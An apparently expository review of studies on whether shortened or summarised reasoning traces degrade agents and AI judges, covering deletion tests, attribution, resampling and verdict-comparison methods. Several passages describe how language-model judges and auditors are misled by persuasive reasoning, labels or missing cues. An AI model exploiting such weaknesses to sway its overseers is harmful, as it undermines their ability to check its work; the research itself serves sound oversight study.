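But the higher average doesn't prove that old reasoning was useless. Deleting a random 5 percent of it also raised the average by 5 points, which the removed content can't easily explain. Full deletion also helped unevenly, raising security scores by 23 points and coding scores by almost nothing. On the full set of 260 tasks, Wang and colleagues tested removing only the 80 percent of reasoning passages that were most predictable to a second model. The average rose by 1.9 points because security scores rose by 22.9, while scores in the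 other three areas fell.

More controlled tests show better which reasoning mattered. Wang and colleagues stopped the agent at a fixed point in an office task and let it continue with different parts of its earlier reasoning:

| Earlier reasoning available | Task score, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the latest part | 0.872 |
| Everything except the latest part | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

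Keeping only the latest reasoning preserved the full score. The agent still needed that reasoning because it hadn't yet turned its current plan into actions or files. In another set of runs from a fixed office state, deleting all reasoning lowered the score less, from 0.872 to 0.815, but the agent wrote about four times as much new reasoning (7,491 versus 1,817 by the paper's count).

The result changed once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk. It then scored 0.759 whether or not the system deleted its reasoning, because the file contained the result of the earlier work. Deletion still increased the agent's new reasoning by a factor of about 2.5, from 1,289 to 3,222.

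An error message could serve the same purpose as a saved file. In all nine runs where the agent could still see the message, it went straight to editing the code. When Wang and colleagues hid the message, the agent ran another command in all nine runs and got the same error again.

They also examined 265 points in the agent's work on 31 tasks. At 52 of these points, some plan or conclusion existed only in the reasoning. The agent later repeated a derivation, reasoned further or made a new plan after 67 percent of those 52 points, compared with 36 percent of the other 213. Comparing points within the same task reduced the difference to about 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1 to 37). The direction of the difference matches the experiments, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

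Zhu and colleagues' later system lets a model reopen its earlier reasoning after summarising it. When they removed the commands for doing this, average accuracy on four tests fell from about 60 percent to 53.6 percent. In one mathematics problem, the full system's summary did not keep the fact that John had two Lego sets. The model reopened the original step, found the number and continued.

All these tests measure whether the agent can finish its task, so they don't show that deletion is harmless for a judge or an auditor. A saved program contains the solution but not necessarily the approaches the agent rejected or its reasons for choosing that solution.

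## Does a judge decide worse from a shortened account than from the full one?

Four recent studies found that a judge sometimes decides worse from a shortened account, but can also decide equally well or better. We might expect worse verdicts because the judge may have nothing else to consult, whereas an agent that loses its notes can often finish its task using the files and error messages that are still there.

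None of the four papers compared a judge's verdicts on a reasoning trace with its verdicts on a summary of the same trace, so they provide only indirect evidence about summarised reasoning. Two of them shortened documents that the judge used to check or rate something, and the other two removed a model's reasoning altogether.

### Checking an answer against part of its source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied what a judge needs to see to find errors in an answer. In one case, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to determine the cost. A language model judging the reply alone found no errors in three attempts. Once it could also read the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

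Kumar and colleagues tested how much of the source a judge needs, using 166 answers from a collection in which people had marked the errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 92.7 percent of the marked errors when it had the whole source. It found 90.8 percent when it had only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11 percent of the text. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the short version missed the target they had set before the test.

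They also tried removing those nearest sentences and keeping the rest. The judge then had 89 percent of the source, but its false alarms nearly tripled, probably because a true claim looks unsupported once the sentence supporting it is gone. The amount of text a compressor keeps is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge will do.

The system chose the sentences in the 11 percent version to match the claims the judge was about to check, an advantage that many summaries lack.

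Kumar and colleagues tested how well a judge could find factual errors in summaries of news articles. For each article, they gave the judge the article itself, a reference summary, both or neither. The reference summary was correct, but the person who wrote it had no particular claims in mind. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences it left alone. Guessing scores 50 percent.

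| What the judge could consult | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| The article | 76.9% | 31% |
| The reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| The article and the reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

The judge did no better with the reference summary than without it. Kumar and colleagues explain that two good summaries of an article can select different facts, so the judge treats a true sentence as unsupported when the reference doesn't mention it. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two more runs of the conditions that included the reference summary gave nearly the same scores.

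The result was different for questions with one correct answer, where a judge with the reference answer reached 91.9 percent and a judge with the background text reached 85.2 percent. Part of this gain is automatic, since a correct answer repeats the reference. Still, a short text can serve a judge very well when it contains the one fact the verdict depends on.

Kumar and colleagues also asked the judge to restate the source in its own words before deciding. On a test with long documents, its accuracy fell from 70.0 to 66.5 percent, although the restatements were largely faithful to the source. Accuracy fell even further when the judge instead restated the scoring rules at the same length, so the extra writing may have caused the drop, rather than details lost in the restatement.

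The 98 percent figure is less certain than it looks. The study is a preprint by staff at the company Hosho, and its tests of the 11 percent version and of restatement are single runs with one family of judges. The figures for errors found also depend on a second language model, which decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. On a larger sample, access to the source raised the share of errors found by 26 points under this method, but lowered it by 3 points under a stricter method based on matching quotations. Kumar and colleagues consider the stricter method misleading because it gives credit for quoting a faulty passage without identifying the fault. Their tests on claims that people had already labelled needed no matching, and there the source clearly helped.

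All these tests shortened or replaced source text. A reasoning trace differs because it can contain both the model's mistakes and the evidence against them.

### Removing reasoning and rewording it

In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), judges read records of an agent playing a text game set in a house and had to name the step where the agent went wrong. Each of the 311 records had 30 steps and one error, deliberately caused by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step.

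In one record, the agent is looking for a book. At step 7 it notes that a drawer is empty and plans to try the next one. At step 8, which is the step the judge should name, it reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and heads to the sofa to put the book down, although it never found it.

Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning from the records but kept its actions and what it observed. In a separate test, another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step without changing its meaning. The table gives the share of records in which each judge named the right step:

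| Version of the record | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 311 records | 58.8% | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| All reasoning removed | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| Original, 285 records | 61.1% | 58.6% | not tested |
| Faulty step reworded | 62.5% | 58.9% | not tested |

Removing the reasoning lowered the judges' scores by 42 to 46 percentage points, while rewording the key step made no detectable difference. The rewording test used fewer records because it left out those where the error came at the first step. Its confidence intervals run from about 3 points below the original score to 5 points above it, so a large effect of wording is unlikely.

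The book example shows why removing the reasoning does so much damage. Without it, the judge sees an agent that opens some drawers and then walks to a sofa. The clearest sign of the mistake is the agent's false belief that it had dealt with the book, which appears only in the reasoning. Rewording the reasoning keeps that belief, so the judge can still compare it with the empty drawer at step 7.

The judges were indifferent to wording even though it contained a strong clue to the faulty step, so they apparently made little use of that clue. A simple classifier based on word counts, given each step separately, found the faulty one in all 311 records. The judges also did badly when the reasoning stated the problem outright. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in only 15 percent of the 53 records where that step contained a phrase such as "Repetitive loop", compared with 68 percent of the others.

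This suggests that compressors can rephrase more safely than they can leave words out. "Supplier reportedly insolvent, unconfirmed" could become "unconfirmed reports that the supplier is insolvent" with little risk, but shortening it to "supplier insolvent" would present an unconfirmed report as fact.

The study doesn't show which part of the reasoning the judges needed, because removing it took out true statements, false statements and the agent's plans together. Xu and Gao point out that their rewordings keep the claims, so the rewording test can't show whether judges rely on them. The errors were also artificial and came from one agent system. An error that shows in the agent's actions might be easier to find without the reasoning.

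Another test by Xu and Gao shows that a longer record can be slightly worse. In the original records, the agent's reasoning stops after the error. Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning about the task and left the error unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9 points. GPT-4.1 lost about 4, though this could be chance.

The same added text did far more damage to two smaller models that Xu and Gao had trained on records of this kind. Those models had scored nearly 100 percent without it, and they lost between 31 and 99 points. They had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which doesn't indicate what the agent did wrong. Which details count as cues therefore depends on the judge as well as on the question.

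### Reasoning that misleads the judge

A reasoning trace can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge whether answers were correct, showing them the question and answer either alone or with the reasoning that had led to the answer.

One question was who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" was. The answering model first placed the song on the wrong album, then built a coherent story about a fan who had appeared in the video, and wrongly gave her name as the answer. Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning like this misleads weaker judges because it stays internally consistent after an early mistake.

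On 500 factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, the answering model, Qwen3-8B, got 116 right and 384 wrong. The table shows how four judges did, with counts worked out from the published percentages. The number before each arrow is for the answer alone and the number after it is for the answer with its reasoning:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All mistakes |
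|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 191 → 329 | 18 → 5 | 209 → 334 |
| GPT-4o | 117 → 110 | 13 → 20 | 130 → 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 173 → 90 | 10 → 29 | 183 → 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 110 → 29 | 11 → 51 | 121 → 80 |

Qwen3-8B, the weakest of these judges, accepted far more wrong answers once it saw the reasoning. For 34 percent of all the answers, seeing the reasoning changed its verdict from a correct rejection to a mistaken acceptance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake on only 0.6 percent of the answers, and the reasoning helped it catch many errors it had missed. But it also became too strict, rejecting 51 of the 116 right answers, up from 11.

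Whether the reasoning helps therefore depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose a share p of them is right and each judge keeps the error rates it had on these questions. For Claude, showing the reasoning lowers the acceptance of wrong answers by 21 percentage points and raises the rejection of right ones by 34 points. The change in its accuracy is then

0.21(1 − p) − 0.34p

This is positive when p is below about 0.38 and negative above it. Qwen3-8B has the opposite pattern, because it accepts 36 points more of the wrong answers and rejects 11 points fewer of the right ones:

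−0.36(1 − p) + 0.11p

Qwen3-8B judges more accurately when it sees the reasoning only if more than about 76 percent of the answers are right. Hiding the reasoning would therefore help a credulous judge when most answers are wrong, and an overly suspicious judge when many are right.

Qwen3-8B's results on a school arithmetic test fit this account. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent when it saw the reasoning, but 94 percent of the answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done almost as well. Qwen3-8B accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers with the reasoning and only 12 without it. Error rates vary between tasks, however. Claude rejected slightly fewer right answers on the arithmetic test when it saw the reasoning, so its break-even point of 38 percent applies only to the factual questions.

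When a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looked well organised and plausible even when the answer was wrong.

They then tested what made reasoning convincing by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the time the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 48.6 percent of answers when the reasoning was intact, 39.2 percent when the statements came at the end, and only 18.4 percent when they came at the start. Replacing the statements with false ones usually reduced acceptance too, but more false statements didn't consistently reduce it further.

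Two differences may reconcile this with Xu and Gao's finding that wording hardly matters. Their rewording left the reasoning coherent, whereas the inserted statements interrupted it. The judges' tasks also differed, since one group had to locate an error and the other had to decide whether to trust an answer.

Disrupted reasoning made judges suspicious, so tidier reasoning might make them less suspicious. A compressor usually removes digressions and repeated doubts, which could make the summary more convincing than the full trace even though it contains less evidence. Tu and colleagues didn't test summaries, so this is a guess. They also required the judges to answer without reasoning first. A judge allowed to check the reasoning before answering might be harder to mislead.

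### Rating documents from summaries

Researchers who compare search engines increasingly ask language models to judge which documents are relevant to which queries. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do this from summaries. GPT-4o shortened each document to about 80 or 120 tokens without seeing the query. GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, then rated relevance from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), using either the summary or the full document.

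GPT-4o's ratings agreed with human ratings about equally well whether it read full documents or summaries. The clearest evidence comes from a collection of web documents that averaged 363 tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.493 with the full documents, 0.493 with 80-token summaries and 0.497 with 120-token summaries.

The individual ratings did shift. In the same collection, GPT-4o rated 21.1 percent of the full documents irrelevant, and 26.1 percent of the shorter summaries. Most of the change came from documents it had rated slightly relevant. Human raters had called 37.3 percent irrelevant, so the summaries moved GPT-4o's overall proportions closer to theirs, though not every changed rating was necessarily an improvement.

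Mohtadi and colleagues also used the ratings to rank search systems on two older collections, with 37 systems in one and 59 in the other. They compared these rankings with ones based on human ratings, using an agreement score that is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On the main measure of search quality, GPT-4o's rankings scored 0.91 to 0.94 with summaries and 0.89 to 0.94 with full documents. The order near the top was less stable than the ranking as a whole.

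Rankings can remain stable while individual ratings change because a ranking combines thousands of ratings. If summaries make the judge a little stricter about every system's results, all the scores fall but the order stays the same. This doesn't help someone who needs the right verdict on one document, such as the head of purchasing, who had only one supplier to decide about and no other cases to offset a mistake.

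The stable rankings are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the documents in the two older collections were already short. With 80-token summaries, the total text GPT-4o read, including its instructions, fell only from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens in one collection and from 4.1 to 3.8 million in the other. The collection with longer documents was a better test of shortening, but systems couldn't be ranked on it because the necessary search results weren't available.

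The smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was much less steady. On one of the older collections, it rated 54 percent of documents irrelevant when it read them in full, 30 percent when it read 80-token summaries and 63 percent when it read 120-token summaries. Both judges read the same summaries by GPT-4o, so poor summaries alone can't explain why the judges differed. A summary may be good enough for one model but not for another.

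### When shortening hurts, does nothing or helps

Kumar and colleagues give a precise condition for when a short version loses nothing that matters. Let w be the full situation, h(w) the shortened account of it and a(y, w) the correct verdict on an answer y. The shortened account is adequate if, for any two situations w and w′,

h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

Two situations may share a summary only if they call for the same verdicts. "Supplier insolvent" fails this condition if it could describe both a confirmed bankruptcy and a rumour of one.

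Shortening an account leads to worse decisions when it breaks this condition and the judge has no other way to tell the situations apart. The agent that never found its book is a likely example, since its actions alone could look like those of an agent that had found one. The judge may miss errors or raise false alarms, so counting only the errors it finds can make a bad summary look good.

Shortening makes little difference when it removes only repetition, phrasing or material irrelevant to the judge's question. A compressor can do this most easily when it has the question in advance. Small losses may also cancel out when people use the verdicts only in bulk, as in ranking search systems.

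Shortening an account can help when the omitted text would have swayed the judge without giving it a good reason to change its verdict. The benefit is greatest when the judge can't check the reasoning and many of the answers it sees are wrong. But the evidence for this benefit comes from hiding the reasoning entirely, and a summary might keep the persuasive argument.

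## Why not simply find the words the judge relied on?

If we knew which words in a trace the judge's verdict depended on, we could tell the compressor to keep them. The usual way to look for such words is *token-level attribution*, which scores each token by its effect on a model's output.

The most direct way to score a token is to delete it, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Gradients estimate this change without deletion, by calculating how much the output would change if the numbers that represent the token inside the model changed slightly. Attention scores add up the weight that later tokens give to the token as the model processes the text. Both require less computation than deletion but are less trustworthy. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that such methods have failed basic sanity checks and lack evidence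 that the high-scoring words cause the output.

### Greedy pruning

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, use deletion to study how models rank the tokens of a reasoning trace. Their method, greedy pruning, starts with a question, a trace and a correct answer, and works like this:

1. Delete one token from the trace and have the model calculate how likely the remaining text is.
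2. Put the token back, and do the same for every other token.
3. Permanently remove the token whose deletion left the likelihood highest.
4. Repeat with the shortened trace until it reaches the target length.

The order of removal is the ranking, and the tokens that go first matter least. Let Q be the question, R the reasoning that remains and A the answer. The method can preserve the likelihood of the answer alone,

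log P(A | Q, R)

or the likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer together,

log P(R, A | Q)

Singh and Hakkani-Tür use the joint version by default because it gave better results.

They examined 1,000 solutions to school arithmetic problems. Numbers and equations remained much longer than average, while pronouns and other references such as "she" and "this" were among the first tokens removed. Words for quantities, such as "half" or "remaining", were removed sooner than symbols. In an invented example, "She has 3 boxes of 12 pens, so she has 3 × 12 = 36 pens" might shrink to "3 boxes of 12 pens, 3 × 12 = 36".

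The ranking does capture something useful. Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened traces, and these models answered more questions correctly than models trained on traces that other methods had cut to the same length. One of those methods used importance labels derived from GPT-4.

A token's rank depends on what else remains in the text. A ranking calculated from the full trace predicted later removals less well than one calculated shortly before them. The ranking also depends on the model that does the pruning. A weaker model still kept the equations but treated names and grammatical words differently, and the models trained on its output did worse.

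To find what a judge relied on, we would therefore need the judge's own likelihoods, with its verdict in place of the answer. Singh and Hakkani-Tür didn't try this. A drawback of using the joint version is that it may delete an unusual remark early if little of the later text depends on it, because deleting an improbable token also removes its low probability from the total.

Greedy pruning also takes a lot of computation. Cutting a 250-token trace by 30 percent means scoring about 16,000 versions of it, and the same cut to a 20,000-token trace would mean scoring about 102 million. Singh and Hakkani-Tür needed roughly 20 hours on eight high-end processors to prune 8,000 short traces. Attention might offer a shortcut, since a small network they trained on attention patterns closely predicted the deletion scores on new arithmetic problems (correlation 0.88).

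### Why exact scores can be missing or wrong

Many judges are hosted models that return a verdict but not the internal numbers needed to compute gradients or examine attention. A customer can still delete a word and send the text again, but a bare yes or no hides small changes in how sure the judge is. To detect those changes, the customer has to submit each version many times and compare how often each verdict comes back. Du and colleagues calculated, for a similar comparison, that reliably detecting a change of 10 percentage points can take about 392 samples of each version. At that rate, testing every word of a 1,000-word trace would take about 392,000 calls to the judge.

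The cue may not be in any single word. "The bank hasn't answered our question about whether the supplier can still pay" conveys doubt without using a word that means doubt. Deleting "bank" or "still" changes little, while deleting "hasn't" reverses the sentence's meaning. "Hasn't" would therefore score highly, but we couldn't learn from the score that the cue is an unanswered question. Tokens make this harder because many are only pieces of words, such as "babys" and "itting".

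Scores also fail when the text gives the same cue twice. Suppose the head of purchasing phones the supplier if she sees either "reportedly" or "unconfirmed", and cancels the contract if she sees neither:

| "reportedly" | "unconfirmed" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Phone first |
| Deleted | Present | Phone first |
| Present | Deleted | Phone first |
| Deleted | Deleted | Cancel |

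Deleting either word alone from the full text changes nothing, so both words score zero. A compressor that drops every zero-scoring word would drop both, and she would cancel the contract.

Greedy pruning would avoid this mistake because it recalculates the scores after each deletion, so once one word is gone, the other becomes important. But it would still rank the first word near the bottom, even though that word could have had the same effect. A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be deleted, which gives each of the two words half the credit. The number of versions to test doubles with every extra word, so in practice researchers can only estimate it. Deleting all expressions of uncertainty together would reveal the cue with fewer tests, but it wouldn't identify the exact words.

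Reasoning traces contain a lot of repetition. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz saw this in a five-day student project on how models reason about criminal cases. When they deleted a fact from the charges, the sentences in the trace that changed most were the ones that restated it. They concluded that they would have to remove the restatements as well to see how the model used the fact, but ran out of time.

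Even perfectly accurate scores for the trace's words wouldn't show whether the summary kept the cue. If the compressor turns "reportedly insolvent" into "there are rumours of insolvency", the high-scoring word is gone but the cue remains. Xu and Gao's judges did as well after a rewording as before it, which suggests that such a change is usually harmless. A program that searched the summary for the trace's important words would report a loss anyway. It could also miss a real loss if "unconfirmed" survived but now described a different claim.

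Finally, deletion damages the text. After greedy pruning removed 30 percent of the tokens, 96 percent of the traces had minor surface faults such as missing punctuation or dropped function words, and only 57 percent kept their step-by-step structure fully intact. A language model made these ratings, and it also found that nearly all the traces still had their key quantities. But if a judge's verdict changes after a deletion, the cause may be the broken text rather than the missing information. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o accepted far fewer answers after irrelevant statements interrupted the reasoning.

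### Resampling from a step

Resampling avoids broken text by having the model write the replacement. We cut the trace just before a sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches a given answer. Then we do the same from just after the sentence. The difference between the two shares is the sentence's importance, which Du and colleagues call its *advantage*:

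advantage = share reaching the answer after the step − share before it

In one of their examples, a model working on a geometry problem twice writes that it may have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. It first writes "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. Later, it writes "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". This uncovers a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52 to 94 percent.

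Du and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges can recognise the steps that matter. They collected answers to 180 mathematics questions from small Qwen3 models, with 10 answers per question from each model. They then generated 50 continuations from each step, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2 percent of the steps in the main test qualified.

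Four language models then acted as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and estimated how much that step had changed the chance of the final answer. Du and colleagues scored how well these estimates ranked the steps. Ranking every consequential step above all the others would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.02. Because 50 continuations give only an estimate of a step's true effect, even an ideal judge would have scored about 0.6.

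The best judge scored 0.065. Training models for the task helped mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on traces that ended in a correct answer. Part of the success with wrong answers may come from an easy pattern, since the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its final answer.

These results suggest that telling a compressor to "keep the important steps" may not work, because a model that reads the trace may not recognise them. But Du and colleagues tested only judges with at most 32 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and traces from one family of models. They also measured how important each step was to the model that wrote it, and different steps may matter to a separate judge.

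A step can even be necessary and still have almost no advantage. Du and colleagues show that

advantage = (1 − p) × d

where p is the probability that the model would have written that step anyway, and d is how much better the step does than the alternatives. If the model writes the step 90 percent of the time and the alternatives would lower the chance of the answer by 50 points, the advantage is only 0.1 × 50 = 5 points. That falls below the 10-point threshold, but a reader who never sees the step may be unable to follow the argument.

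Resampling can also miss a cue that lies outside the trace. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 stories in which the author had, by general agreement, behaved badly, and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Its answer was no for 37 stories, and for 95 when the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. But the share of traces with any consequential step fell from 58 to 15 percent. Because the expert's opinion was in the prompt, it could influence every continuation, and the steps that mentioned it had little further effect on the answer.

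### Guilty or innocent

Resampling is more directly useful when the judge itself produced the trace. JeaniceK and colleagues had models decide 92 invented criminal cases as if assisting a court. They focused on 18 ambiguous cases, in which the model reached each verdict at least three times in ten attempts. In one, police found 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat. The law presumed intent to sell above 28 grams, but he said he had bought in bulk for his own use.

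For each case, they replaced single sentences in the model's reasoning with alternatives the model wrote, and let it continue to a verdict. Some replacements made little difference, while others shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 40 to 100 percentage points. The most important sentences usually recalled facts of the case. In the earlier work on mathematics that introduced the method, the most important sentences mostly made a plan or expressed doubt. The kind of sentence a compressor should protect may therefore depend on the task.

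Attention was a poor guide to these sentences. It went mainly to recent text, and its correlation with a sentence's effect on the verdict was only 0.23. This doesn't contradict the 0.88 that Singh and Hakkani-Tür found. They trained a network to combine attention from every part of the model and predict deletion scores for single tokens, whereas JeaniceK and colleagues averaged attention over whole sentences and compared it with changes in the verdict.

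They also tried a method that needed less computation. They inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". In the cocaine case, the scores shifted sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia, then returned to neutral after the next sentence, where the man explained that the scale was for his diet. This method needs access to the model's token scores, so it won't work with a judge that returns only a verdict.

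The methods rarely picked out the same sentences. That may be because JeaniceK and colleagues used different models for different methods, and they compared the results only by eye. With 18 cases and five days of work, the project provides only tentative evidence about which sentences matter in legal reasoning.

### Asking the judge

It would be much easier to ask the judge what it relied on. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a judge's explanation can be trusted. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries of the same document and explained their choices. The first summary was labelled as written by a language model and the second as written by older summarising software. In the clearest test, the same language model had written both, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either.

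The table shows how far the labels moved verdicts towards the summary labelled as a language model's, compared with verdicts on unlabelled summaries. The ranges cover the five judges:

| Instructions to the judge | Shift in verdicts |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 29 to 51 points |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first | 55 to 71 points |
| Write down the evidence, then score from it alone | 0 to 1 point |

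Asking the judges to reason more carefully made them more susceptible to the labels. Under the brief instructions, even a meaningless badge moved three of the five judges by 42 to 49 points.

The labels sometimes changed a judge's explanation even when they did not change its verdict. Tapwal and colleagues checked whether judges that gave the same verdict with and without labels used language in their explanations that fitted the label. About 43 percent of Mistral's explanations did, and 25 to 35 percent of Llama's, but at most 10 percent for the other three models. An explanation that follows the label is poor evidence of what the judge found in the text.

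Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the verdict stayed the same. These scores are hard to believe because two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula, so the explanations would have to be less alike than that. In a separate test, where they padded one summary with redundant sentences, the same measure gave a more plausible 0.08 to 0.28.

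Their remedy is to have the judge record its evidence before it states a preference. The judge first writes notes on each of the four criteria, with supporting quotations, and can't edit the notes afterwards. It then scores both summaries from the notes alone, and the totals decide the verdict. The judge still sees the labels, but it has less opportunity to choose a winner first and look for reasons later.

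The shifts were small partly because this judge called a tie for 82 to 94 percent of the unlabelled pairs. That was usually reasonable, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But ties can't be the whole explanation, because judges told to consider the four criteria also called a tie in 71 to 84 percent of unlabelled pairs and mostly stopped once they saw the labels. A harder test would use pairs in which one summary is clearly better, to see whether fixing the evidence also makes the judge miss real differences.

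Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, and their accounts of what happened when they swapped the labels contradict each other. When the two summaries were identical, the labels had almost no effect, so they may matter mainly when the judge can find a difference to use as a reason.

Fixed evidence makes a verdict easier to check, because a reader can compare the quotations with the text. But the judge's notes also shorten the text, and if the judge leaves a cue out of them, that cue can't affect its scores.

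## How can the lost information be found by comparing versions?

To find out what a summary lost, we give the judge several versions of the same notes, each differing in one kind of information, and see which differences change its verdicts. We don't need to know which words the judge relied on, so this works even when it returns only a verdict.

The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the question and the correct verdict for every case.
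2. Have the judge decide every case from the full text and from the shortened text, several times each.
3. Count the cases where the verdict changed, separately in each direction.
4. Save the text at every stage, to see where the cue vanished.
5. Name the kinds of information that might be missing.
6. Delete each kind from the full text (a *removal test*) and restore each kind to the shortened text (an *add-back test*).
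7. Add irrelevant text of the same length instead, and also have the judge decide again from the unchanged summary.
8. Confirm the result on fresh cases.

### Counting the verdicts that change

Suppose a model has investigated 200 suppliers for the purchasing department, and a compressor has summarised each reasoning trace. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the buyer should phone the supplier before cancelling. Two experienced buyers have read the original emails and press cuttings and agreed on the correct verdict for each supplier.

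The correct verdicts have to come from somewhere other than the judge. If we treated its verdict on the trace as correct, we would count a loss whenever the trace misled the judge and the summary didn't.

| | Right from the summary | Wrong from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the trace | 130 | 40 |
| Wrong from the trace | 12 | 18 |

The judge is right in 170 cases from the trace and 142 from the summary. Behind that difference of 28 are 52 changed verdicts, 40 lost and 12 gained. McNemar's test measures how surprising such an uneven split would be if neither version were better. It ignores the other 148 cases because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, pairs on which two measurements agree carry no information about a difference between them. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

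χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 28² / 52 ≈ 15.1

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value this large would turn up about once in 10,000 experiments. A more cautious version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 14.0 here.

When few verdicts change, we can treat each change as a coin toss and calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight cases and breaks one. For nine coin tosses, that probability is about 4 percent.

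Smaller losses take more cases to detect. If about a quarter of the verdicts change, as they do here, 100 cases are enough to detect a 14-point drop four times out of five, but a 5-point drop takes about 800. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which two models' 241 disagreements split 121 to 120. Separating them would take about 2.4 million cases, more than any practical test could include.

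We should also keep the cases that the judge gets wrong when it reads the trace. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of long agent tasks, includes only tasks that an agent had solved without compaction. With the best compactor, agents still solved 68.5 percent of them. Selecting tasks this way can reveal losses but not gains, and some of the losses may be tasks that the agent had solved by luck. *CompAct-Bench* acknowledges that its conclusions depend on this selection. If we had kept only the 170 cases that the judge got right from the trace, we would have reported that it lost 40, or 24 percent, instead of a net drop of 14 points.

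### Why the judge should decide more than once

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models acting as judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1.

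A stable total can hide these changes. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in another, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of them. Four items were rejected only in the first run, and three only in the second. It accepted the sound versions of the same items every time, so the randomness probably matters most in cases that are difficult for the judge.

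In the supplier example, the judge decides each version five times and we take the majority verdict. More attempts help, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had judges answer each question 50 times, found little benefit beyond about 20. The five attempts still count as one case in McNemar's test because they all concern the same supplier.

Repeated scoring doesn't correct a judge's consistent errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found that each model erred in its own direction, and that averaging more scores made the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

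### Finding the stage where the cue vanished

Text may pass through several compressors, as when an agent writes a working note and a memory system later condenses it. If we save every version, we can look for the earliest one that lacks the cue.

The method used to compare versions can affect where the loss appears to occur. In a pilot with ten sessions, Kwon saved the source, the agent's note and the stored memory. Kwon's software flagged a loss of stance between source and note in nine sessions, and between note and memory in only one. This suggested that the agent had failed to record the stance. But Kwon also read the texts and found some expression of stance in nine of the ten notes, which suggested that most of the loss came later.

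The two counts measure different things, since a note can contain a hedge and still lack an attribution or a date. Automatic scoring also wrongly counted rewording as loss, as when "(unconfirmed)" became "pending confirmation". Kwon considers the pilot unresolved. Giving each saved version to the judge would be a better test. If the judge decides to phone the supplier after reading the note but not after reading the memory, the memory system lost the cue.

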